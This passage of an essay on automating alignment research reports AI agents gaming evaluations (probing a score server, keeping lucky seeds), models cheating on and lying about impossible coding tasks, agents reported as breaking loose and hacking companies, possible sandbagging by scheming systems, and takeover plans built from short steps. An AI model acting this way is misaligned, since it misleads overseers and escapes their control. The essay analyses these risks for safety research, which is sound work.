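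This evidence leaves little doubt that machines can produce checkable mathematics at scale. It is weaker evidence about alignment theory, because each problem was precisely stated before the AI system started. For the unit distance result, OpenAI could give the model a list of problems.

### An automated researcher for experiments

Irving favours theory because proofs give AI systems a clean target, but experiments can have a target too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Anthropic's AI agents an open alignment problem and a score to raise. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

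The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. On the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. A training method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. For example, suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model trains on the weak model's answers and is right 70% of the time, the method has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

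Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents because they had many more working hours and could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. Still, few research groups could make that much progress for $18,000.

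Each agent worked in a separate sandbox, where it proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. In early trials, they did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because they then rushed into full training runs without first testing doubtful assumptions in a small experiment. But they did better when each began with a different broad direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

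Some of the successful ideas were unlike anything the researchers would have tried. One method, which scored 0.75, used the strong model's internal grouping of the training examples. It prioritised examples whose label from the weak model matched their neighbours' labels, and discarded half of the data. The researchers could still understand all the methods, and said that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

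The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The server they submitted answers to returned only a score, but some agents worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On mathematics questions, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary.

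The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers chose chat answers as the main task partly because that task was harder to game. Since the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on questions that weren't used to choose it.

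Results in other settings were mixed. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics because it depended on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. When the researchers tried a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out enough of what the model already knew, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

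Anthropic's later project, in which agents repaired ten kinds of alignment failure, closed many of these loopholes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made each agent submit a trained model rather than a list of answers, so that it never saw the test questions. The agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it learned the result, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code. The agents also had to improve scores on several tests at once. When they aimed at only one, the improvement did not generalise. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%, and was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most attempts.

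In the same project, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving some agents a human idea to start from made no difference to the final score, so the most useful thing people contributed in this setting was the tests.

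### Does theory still have an advantage?

Anthropic's two projects show that AI agents can also automate alignment experiments, wherever someone can supply a decent way to score the results. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws in the evaluations.

Proof checkers are more reliable than experiments because they reject every invalid proof, however many an agent submits. An agent running experiments can train 100 copies of a model and benefit from the one that happened to do well. A theorem also applies wherever its assumptions hold, so it needs no transfer test there. For example, a theorem about debates with five rounds covers all of them, whereas a method tuned on chat answers may fail on code. Ideas can also be tested faster in theory. A counterexample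 can refute a conjecture within seconds, while a single training run in the weak-to-strong project took up to two hours, even with small models.

However, an agent could exploit a formal statement much as it exploits a score. For example, if a developer asks for a proof that some training method is safe and lets the agent define "safe", the agent could choose a definition that every method satisfies. People can prevent this by writing the statement themselves, or by reading it as closely as Szeider read OpenAI's. That is probably easier than anticipating every flaw in a test, because they can read the whole statement. But a short theorem about neural networks could rest on hundreds of lines of definitions, and an error in any of them might make the theorem meaningless.

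Experiments have the advantage of measuring real networks. If an agent's method makes a model less deceptive on tests the agent never saw, a developer can use the method straight away.

The case for theory is strongest for questions that no current experiment can test, such as how well a method would supervise a superintelligence. It can't depend on machines being able to do theory but not experiments. Even if theory is easier to automate, that advantage may be brief. Irving expects AI systems to become good at work that is harder to check too, and told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't think their ability to do it lags by years.

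### AI results in alignment theory itself

AI has so far contributed little to alignment theory. AI systems have proved few, if any, new theorems in the field, and none was well known by early December 2026. None of the mathematical results described above is about alignment.

Some of this mathematics is close to alignment theory. The theorems about debate belong to complexity theory, as do the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem resembles a question about oversight, since it implies that an ordinary computer can estimate a quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs without exponentially more looks at the data than the quantum algorithm needs. The result suggests that current models can handle the kind of mathematics that scalable oversight uses, though it doesn't provide a way to supervise an AI system.

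One reason for the lack of results is that Resolution started only in June. It also expects its early automation to look more like ordinary programming with AI agents than like the Erdős result, where OpenAI's model could work alone through a large set of well-defined problems. People and models would instead go back and forth while gradually building something large. This makes sense in a field with few well-defined problems, but it means that progress will depend more on people's time than the results in pure mathematics did.

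A model could attempt some of the field's problems today. Resolution says that research on heuristic arguments has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, which people outside alignment might be able to settle. Prover-estimator debate also leaves mathematical questions open, such as whether a practical procedure can find the estimator whose existence the theorem proves, and whether a new protocol could handle long proofs in which every step must hold.

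Formalising existing theorems would be an easier start. People took about a year to find and correct the error in the prover-estimator theorem, while Logical Intelligence's system translated the unit distance argument in less than a week. Putting the main theorems about debate into Lean might expose other errors. It would also give AI systems formal definitions to use in new conjectures, which the 2024 attempt to prepare the field lacked.

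A fair test of premise 3 would be to publish a dated list of open conjectures in alignment theory, let AI systems work on them for six months, and count how many they settle and how many of the answers lead anyone to change a proposed training method. If they settled most of the list but nobody changed a method as a result, AI systems that are better at proofs would not help until the field had better questions.

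## Research judgements that no proof checker can make

Lean can check any number of proofs, but somebody has to decide what the theorems should be about. Premise 4 is that people and AI systems can make these judgements well enough, although no software can confirm that the judgements are right.

### A correct proof about the wrong property

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a medical AI system is honest. A theorist defines a system as honest if every sentence it produces is true, and an engineer adds a filter that blocks any sentence not in a database of established facts. If the database contains no errors, the proof takes a few lines, and Lean accepts it. A patient then asks whether a drug is safe. The system answers, truthfully, that nobody in the trial died of heart failure, but it doesn't mention that 40 people died of strokes.

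The theorist could add a condition that an answer must leave the reader with more accurate beliefs. This rules out the answer about heart failure, but it also rules out an accurate report of the only trial so far if that trial's result was misleading, and it allows a system to frighten people into true beliefs. Lean can confirm that the new definition is stricter than the old one, but it can't check whether either captures what patients mean by honesty, because that is not a mathematical question.

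In alignment theory, the 2018 debate theorem had a correct proof, but its definition of optimal play left out the limits of real debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the field's core concepts, such as reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), have "holes and gaps" that those of more established fields don't. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

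### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the overall safety assessment

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how such judgements could go wrong when AI systems do the research. It appeared in May, a month before two of its four authors, Irving and Pfau, helped to launch Resolution. These two founders had therefore already set out many of the objections to their own plan.

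The paper describes a hypothetical developer that builds a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N works with people on aligning Agent N+1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, from all the evidence, of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the research on Agent N+2.

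The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If many such assessments each put the risk at 1%, about one in a hundred of the agents assessed should turn out to be dangerous. If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate the chance that people can judge that research.

This plan could fail because the agents sabotage it, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though in that case the developer would at least know it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even agents that are not scheming could produce research that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

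Their argument depends on Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies, has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks cause little trouble. People can't write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but they recognise a bus at once, so they can train a model to do the same.

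Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists recover from such mistakes because they can test most of their ideas, while psychologists, whose ideas are harder to test, recover less well. Alignment researchers cannot count on recovering at all, because a developer who trusts a mistaken safety assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

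A safety assessment relies on several judgements that no proof checker can make. Researchers cannot put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how far the results apply to the real situation. They also have to combine many results that may share a weakness and decide which lines of research deserve more effort.

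Even research that looks clear-cut involves judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour either finds some or doesn't, but it also chooses which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. At first, people would set the agents' targets and write the safety assessments. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment and draft the assessments, and people would review the work, more like a funding body. A flaw in one of the agents' measures would then affect all the research that tried to improve scores on it.

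### Why people may miss more of the errors

Errors can enter a safety assessment in two ways. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research is wrong and nobody notices. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is correct, within its stated uncertainty, but someone combines them wrongly. Human researchers make both sorts of error. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors may be harder to spot when AI systems do the research:

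- Training rewards AI systems for work that human judges approve. On tasks that people judge badly, the remaining errors will be the ones that people tend to miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model that is taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer would not think to check.
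- Copies of one model share their parameters and training data, so their errors resemble one another more than those of different people do.
- Agents produce far more research. Reviewers have less time for each piece, and the connections between pieces become harder to trace.
- A solution for superintelligence may depend on concepts or rules of thumb that people cannot follow at all.

Some evidence already suggests that training for approval has this effect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, attributes such behaviour mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, not to deliberate sabotage. A false claim to have finished an impossible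 task is easy to catch, but the same incentives might also lead AIs to make false claims about what an experiment implies, which could be much harder to catch.

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project gives some support to the point about unfamiliar mistakes, since the researchers had predicted none of the tricks their agents used to raise their scores. But the researchers did find the tricks, so an unfamiliar error is not always hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Reviewers will also have AI help, which could make up for some of the difference.

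### Ten tests that share a flaw

Ten papers might each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if all ten assume the same theory of how a model acquires its persona, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten papers with nothing in common.

Tests that might share a flaw can be much less reliable together than independent tests. Suppose that each of ten tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten million times. If there is instead a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes all of them miss, all ten miss it at least 5% of the time, even though each test alone still misses it 20% of the time.

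| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

After five tests, more tests of the same kind barely reduce the chance of a miss. Treating all ten tests as independent would understate that chance by a factor of nearly 500,000, even with the right error rate for every test. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 1% would help far more than running another 90 tests.

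The 5% figure can't come from the tests, because ten passes look the same whether the model is safe or every test shares the flaw. If one researcher puts the chance of a shared flaw at 5% and another at 0.5%, their final estimates will differ tenfold, and no further test of the same kind will show who is right. They have to argue about whether the assumption behind the tests is true, which is a fuzzy task.

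Checking tests in pairs will not always reveal a connection between them. Suppose that tests A and B miss independently, each half the time, and that test C misses exactly when A and B give the same result. Any two of the tests look independent, but all three miss together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for independent tests. The connections can also change from one agent to the next. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every result based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

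A developer could avoid combining hundreds of papers by asking an agent to select the few that matter most, but would then have to trust the selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture the findings of a large body of work. The developer would score these pieces by how well another agent, given only them, could predict the conclusions of the whole body. People could then check the new work closely. However, a mistaken assumption behind the original research might well carry over into the new work, since the score rewards reproducing the original conclusions.

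### Two remedies and what they lack

If people approve wrong answers on a task, agents trained on human approval will learn to give those answers. Bowkis and colleagues see two other ways to train agents for such tasks.

One approach is to train agents on related tasks that people can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over to the tasks they can't. For example, a developer who wants agents to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This might teach them a lot about what makes models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agents will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developer could not easily tell, because checking whether the skill carried over requires grading the agents' experiment designs, which people cannot do.

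A good enough theory of how networks generalise would fill this gap, and Resolution's work on learning theory aims to produce one. But researchers would need the theory before they could rely on agents trained in this way, so they could not safely leave the hardest judgements in developing it to those agents.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which could improve the grading by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces would still need judgement. For example, experts may also disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Breaking up the task helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

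Someone also has to recombine the pieces. In the original version of debate this is simple, because the pieces form a logical argument. In a safety assessment they are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate accounts for this dependence, but only among a few subclaims at a time. If each paper could be right or wrong, the number of combinations doubles with every paper added, so ten papers have 1,024 combinations and 100 have about 10^30.

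### Using human taste on the definitions

Resolution acknowledges these worries and expresses hope that theory and experiment will catch different errors. The two-filter calculation also applies to safety assessments. Suppose that, in addition to the ten tests, the developer has a theoretical argument that would wrongly pass a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the argument's errors are independent of the flaw that the tests may share, adding it reduces the 5% to 1%, which no number of similar tests could do. But the argument and the tests might use the same definition of honesty. A system that misleads in a way the definition allows would then pass both, and the figure could stay at 5%.

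Resolution also proposes using people's research taste to choose definitions, which is where machines have the least taste. It compares this to the way some sciences put successful young researchers in charge of large laboratories, so that one person's taste guides the work of many. It also calls for people who are good at recognising taste in others, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to deliberately pass that skill on to models.

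AI systems can help people choose definitions by quickly showing what each one implies. An AI system could search for the most misleading system that satisfies the first definition of honesty, and might find the answer about heart failure within minutes. It could also try to prove that two definitions are equivalent. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined mechanical calculation in very different ways, and the proof that both definitions cover the same functions helped persuade mathematicians that the definitions captured the idea. A proof that several dissimilar definitions of honesty are equivalent would be the same kind of evidence, though weaker if a single AI model had proposed them all.

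David Africa, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026) that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions. For example, a theorist could define a persona as a state to which a model's behaviour keeps returning, as a hidden variable, or as a cluster in the network's internal activity. Of five research agendas that Africa's team was considering, three explicitly lacked the right precise questions. AI systems could suggest 20 definitions, but people still had to judge which one captured the concern. Africa thought that this modest help might double the speed of the work, and expected no dramatic change within 18 months.

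That forecast is uncertain. Africa described the quantitative evidence about this ability as thin. The same post tentatively predicted that automation of well-specified mathematics would lag six to twelve months behind automation of machine learning experiments, but by October AI systems were proving famous conjectures. One of those proofs, of the Unique Games Conjecture, introduced a new kind of code, so AI systems can invent useful concepts when a precise problem shows whether the concept works. But there is no comparable problem whose solution would show that a definition of honesty is right.

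### Automating the checkable work first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can check and using it to improve the rest. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In "normal science", they can use experiments or mathematics to test an idea. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

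People have a much better record of judging normal science than conceptual research, in which disagreements persist. Carlsmith thinks that most experimental work on alignment is normal science, and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Alignment theory includes both kinds of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* classes theorems that a computer can check as non-conceptual, but adds in the same footnote that much of the value of formal work is supposed to come from capturing an intuitive idea in mathematics. No formal method can show whether the mathematics captures the idea.

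Once AI systems can do the checkable research, Carlsmith would have them run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether a debate between AI systems helps those people spot the mistakes. They could also study how well a model's good work on easy tasks carries over to harder tasks that people can still grade, to help predict how it will do on tasks people can't grade.

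Carlsmith wants automated researchers who match the best human experts, so evaluators need to recognise work at that level but don't yet have to follow arguments that only a superintelligence could produce. He is cautiously optimistic that getting that far won't require a major conceptual advance, though he accepts that combining the evidence into an argument for safety is partly conceptual work.

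Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same experiments but are less confident that good results would carry over. An experimenter can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of. A method that caught 95% of them might catch few of the mistakes nobody has thought of, which are the ones most likely to survive in a safety assessment.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected, in an online discussion of Carlsmith's essay, that conceptual errors pervade ordinary experiments as well. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemical signals they release, and found that some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. The shorter time seemed to come from measuring how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, on the unstated assumption that the cells were reabsorbing it. Wentworth thinks that most of it drifts out instead. Repeating the experiments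 would confirm both numbers, because each measurement is accurate, so somebody has to realise that one of them measures the wrong thing.

Carlsmith replied that this realisation takes conceptual thinking, but that scientists can test it by experiment once an AI system has suggested it. Wentworth answered that people can check the problems an AI system points out, but not its claim that there are no others. Carlsmith thinks that biology and capability research face the same difficulty, and that companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve it.

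Alignment researchers face the same difficulty with models that can detect an audit. Repeating the audit won't reveal the problem, so someone has to think of the possibility first. Commercial pressure will probably make AI systems better at noticing such possibilities, but mostly where overlooking one costs a company money soon enough for the company to learn from the loss.

Cotton-Barratt allows for this problem when he divides alignment work into empirical, conceptual and direct work. He counts the design of tests and measures as conceptual, although in practice it is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part. He sees little need to speed up the automation of experiments, because doing so requires much the same abilities as automating capability research. It is more useful to prepare what the automated experimenters will lack, especially a better account of what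 they should measure.

Direct work might involve auditing a system's training data or supervising the system during training. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers may become better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, they could end up with a worse system by choosing the training method with the best score than by following their best guess. But without conceptual progress, they would have little reason to be confident that the same method would work on the next generation of systems. He thinks anyone who automated conceptual research well would be "approximately done", because the resulting system could work out how to automate the rest and how far to trust it.

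### What theory removes and what it moves

For the proofs themselves, a proof checker removes several of the difficulties that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Lean is just as reliable when there are many proofs, strange mistakes or persuasive writing, and it can verify arguments that nobody understands.

Proof checking helps much less with correlated errors. A hundred theorems that use one definition of honesty all share any flaw in it, as the ten tests shared theirs, and proving another hundred gives no further reason to trust the definition. The other difficulties also return if AI systems write the definitions. A model trained for human approval will tend to propose definitions that look right to people. If a definition uses concepts people cannot follow, they may have a verified proof of a statement none of them understands.

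However, the judgements that remain are easier to find than those in a large programme of experiments, where any scenario, transcript or report may contain a questionable choice. The definitions behind a theorem might fill a few pages, and 20 experts could spend a month examining them. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible if researchers can reuse a few definitions than if every result needs a new one. But a mistake in those definitions could make all the results that rely on them irrelevant.

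Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a body of research and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could run the same exercise on formal definitions. If reviewers caught flawed definitions much more often than equally serious flaws in experiments, theory would be reducing the problem of undetected errors. If they missed both about equally often, theory would only move the problem into the definitions, where each missed flaw could do more damage.

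## Relying on AI researchers whose own alignment is uncertain

Even if people choose the definitions well, AI systems would do most of the remaining research, and nobody can yet show that those systems are aligned. Premise 5 is that developers can rely on them anyway. Critics call this circular, arguing that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to use unless someone had already solved alignment.

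### The charge of circularity

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares pose a dilemma for plans like OpenAI's Superalignment (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). They argue that an AI no smarter than people could not solve alignment and, if honest, would admit this. An AI that could solve alignment would have to outdo humanity's geniuses, and they argue that nobody should build or trust such an AI until someone has solved alignment.

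The dilemma depends on whether solving alignment takes more or less ability than a misaligned AI would need to overpower humanity. Nobody has measured either level, but Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that solving alignment takes more, which would mean that Carlsmith's "sweet spot" between the two levels does not exist.

Even if the sweet spot exists, AI may pass through it quickly. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that Yudkowsky helped write, argues that AI is unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips.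 MIRI expects weak AI to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AI to fall well outside the human range. Developers who plan to pause at a human-level researcher might therefore find no such stage.

In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures but, by Resolution's account, had less research taste than the best people. This unevenness could suit Resolution, which can use a system that is superhuman at proofs and mediocre at strategy. But it may not last, because Irving does not expect the skills that are harder to check to lag by years.

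Alignment is also an unusually bad subject to ask an untrusted AI about. Researchers who distrust an AI chemist can test the drug it recommends on mice, but they may not learn whether an AI's advice on training a superintelligence was good until they have trained one.

### The step-by-step reply

Defenders of automated alignment reply that each AI has to solve only part of the problem. A modestly capable, adequately aligned system helps people align a slightly more capable successor, which helps with the next, so no system has to align one much smarter than itself. People find each generation's work harder to check, but they also have more AI labour to help them. If a superintelligence builds something no person can inspect, a slightly weaker one can inspect it.

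The reply also lowers U. Thousands of copies of a good researcher, each working on projects that would take a person a year, could together achieve more than any genius, even if no copy is a genius. Defenders ask why copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

The plan is structured like a proof by induction, which shows that something is true of the first case and that, if it is true of one case, it is true of the next. It needs a sound first system and a reliable way to make each successor sound too.

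### What must hold at the first step

The first system must be able to do research that helps align its successor, and aligned well enough to do so without causing a disaster. Developers also need good reason to believe it is aligned. A system that has done no serious harm may be unable to do any yet.

Some people who work closely with current models think well of them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* considers whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would want after full reflection, or what the median human would want. It finds the choice close but would probably pick Claude. But Claude 3 Opus was far from able to do a top researcher's work, so this is weak evidence about the system that the plan needs.

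The agents of 2026 were more capable and more worrying. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, and in July they hacked other companies. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and they debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. This matters for the defenders' question about copies, because if a thousand copies can influence one another, a developer can't learn how they will behave by testing one. The incidents show that a leading laboratory could not take the alignment of its own agents for granted, though they don't show that nobody can build an adequately aligned first system.

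Defenders of this approach need an AI system only to follow instructions on research projects much like the ones it trained on, which is a narrower requirement than good character. They see no obvious reason why it would stop following them. Critics answer that models still cheat on hour-long programming tasks, even though software can catch much of that cheating. They add that a year of useful research takes general problem-solving, and that a system that can reason its way around any obstacle in a project can also reason about why it is doing the project and what it would do with more power.

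Irving rejects a related argument that models will not learn to attempt to take over the world. His 80,000 Hours interviewer attributed to Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, the view that developers will mostly train models on tasks that last a week or at most a month, which is too short for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile. Irving calls this completely wrong because a long plan can consist of short steps. A model might write a plan in a week and then carry it out over several years, in steps that each take less than a week. If it has learned to correct its own mistakes on week-long tasks, it may be able to join the steps together.

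For the same reason, Irving doubts that a developer can give a model the ability to plan without also giving it much of what makes a misaligned model dangerous. Planning means finding intermediate goals that help with a final one, and resources and self-preservation help with almost any final goal. He sees no strong argument that a model that cheats in small ways would become good when it discovers it could do something much worse.

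A model with a hidden goal might also deliberately do its alignment research badly. Carlsmith thinks such goals may not arise by default in the systems developers want to use, and that developers may be able to detect or prevent them if they do. He thinks getting safe research out of a scheming system is possible but "quite scary".

### How an error could travel along the chain

Each later step must meet the same conditions as the first, but with a stronger system. The current generation must be good enough at alignment research to align the next one, and it must not pass on its own faults. The jump in ability between them must be small enough for the current generation's methods to keep working, and people must be able to stop the process if a step fails.

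If alignment is all or nothing and has a 98% chance of surviving each step from one generation to the next, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 49% chance of surviving 35. This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that no generation repairs a fault in the one before.

In a slightly richer model, each generation can correct misalignment it inherits. Suppose misalignment is a single number, the first system has one unit of it, and each new generation adds one unit through new mistakes. The outcome then depends on how much of the inherited misalignment each generation passes on.

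| Share passed on | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 120% | 10 | 32 | 225 |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of AI researchers passes on a fixed percentage of its misalignment to the next, which adds one unit of its own. At 50%, the total never rises above two units, however long the chain. At 120%, it grows without limit and reaches 187 units after 20 generations, even if the first system is perfectly aligned. A good start is therefore not enough if each generation amplifies the misalignment it inherits.

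The share could exceed 100% if a system generates and grades the training data for its successor, because a slight bias would then affect both the examples and the grades. People reading the data might not notice the bias. In the owl experiment, for example, one model passed a preference to another through lists of numbers. The supervising system is also least likely to notice flaws that it shares with its successor.

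Fixing one problem in a model can create another. Irving told 80,000 Hours about work by David Africa in which training models to be consistent could accidentally make their written reasoning harder to follow. In separate research, much lighter training avoided this. A developer who checked only consistency would have counted the heavier training as an improvement.

Irving explains what the chain lacks with a thought experiment. If developers could bring a perfectly aligned superintelligence back from the future to supervise its own training, the training would go well, possibly even with today's algorithms. In practice, they have to use weaker models to guide stronger ones. He hopes there is a region of good behaviour within which each round of training brings a model closer to being good. In the table's terms, the share passed on would be below 100% inside this region and above 100% outside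 it, so a good start would matter after all. He also thinks an algorithm might have no such region, in which case enough training would make almost any model behave badly, however it started.

Whether corrections carry over from one generation to the next may depend on what alignment consists of. If it has a compact core that stays the same at every level of ability, a system with that core might pass it on intact. If it consists of thousands of separately learned cases, each generation will meet new ones. For example, stopping a model from inventing facts does little to stop it from flattering users. Critics compare this with computer security, where engineers keep patching holes while new features add more. Defenders who expect many small corrections to produce alignment therefore need a reason to think that corrections at one level of ability prepare a system for the next.

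### Whether a human-level researcher is easier to align

To judge how difficult alignment is, Carlsmith now asks whether people can build an "alignment MVP", a term based on Leike's minimum viable product. He means AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He used to ask whether people could work out by themselves how to build an aligned superintelligence, but he now thinks that was the wrong question.

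Carlsmith argues that building a safe AI researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which is almost a matter of logic because an aligned superintelligence could do a top researcher's job. Building the researcher might also be possible even if building the superintelligence directly is not. He thinks the researcher is much easier to build, though he grants that people can dispute this. He points out that hardly anyone imagines people designing superintelligence by hand. Most expect people to automate capability research first and let the automated researchers continue, so it is natural to consider the same route for alignment.

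Carlsmith also gives a reason to think useful systems will come before a loss of control. He expects any AI able to escape human control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, and notes that it would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, for instance to ensure its successors shared its goals. If so, someone would probably have AI capable of such research for at least a while before humans lost control.

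This argument has a gap, because an AI that was very good at hacking and persuasion might take control before it learned to do alignment research. Even without this gap, the argument would show only that AI could do alignment research in time, and developers would still have to get safe research out of the system. It also doesn't address one side of Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma, because research as good as the best human work may not be enough to solve alignment.

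Carlsmith accepts that alignment may be too hard for any amount of research at the level of the best humans, even if that research went into building somewhat more capable systems to continue the work. In that case, people could refrain from building superintelligence or try to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers. An emulated researcher might have human-like values from the start, whereas an AI has to acquire them through training. Automated alignment research could still produce evidence that the problem is too hard, which could help persuade people to stop.

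People could let an alignment MVP do research while they evaluate its work, and intervene only when they find a problem. This weakens the objection that relying on it is circular, because they need to trust the system only to the extent that they can't catch its mistakes in time. How much trust that requires depends on the judgements that people find hardest to make.

### What a checked proof adds

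An AI system's recommendation of a training method for its successor is only as reliable as the system's judgement and honesty. But if the system supplies a proof that the method has a certain property, and the proof checker Lean accepts it, the theorem is true regardless of who wrote the proof.

Suppose that a system is right about 60 of 100 questions. If it acts as an adviser, the reader can't tell which 40 answers are wrong. As a prover, it might deliver 45 theorems, all of them true, and fail on the other 55 questions, so its unreliability mostly wastes computing power. Developers can therefore use a system for this kind of work that they would not trust as an adviser, which makes the first step of the chain easier.

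People still have to trust the system's choice of what to prove. Suppose a system could prove 50 theorems about a training method. Forty-five show that the method is safe under some assumptions, and the other five show that it fails under assumptions closer to real training. A system with poor judgement might prove only the 45, and a reader who saw only those would get a false impression of the method's safety, even though every theorem was true. People can choose the questions themselves, but then the research can go only as fast as they think of good ones.

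A proof checker also doesn't constrain what a system does when it isn't writing proofs. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was general-purpose, and using such a model for theory carries much the same risk of it breaking loose as using it for programming. A system that knew only mathematics would be safer. In terms of the dilemma, it could become far better at proofs before it reached D. But it would know nothing about neural networks or people, so it couldn't help choose definitions.

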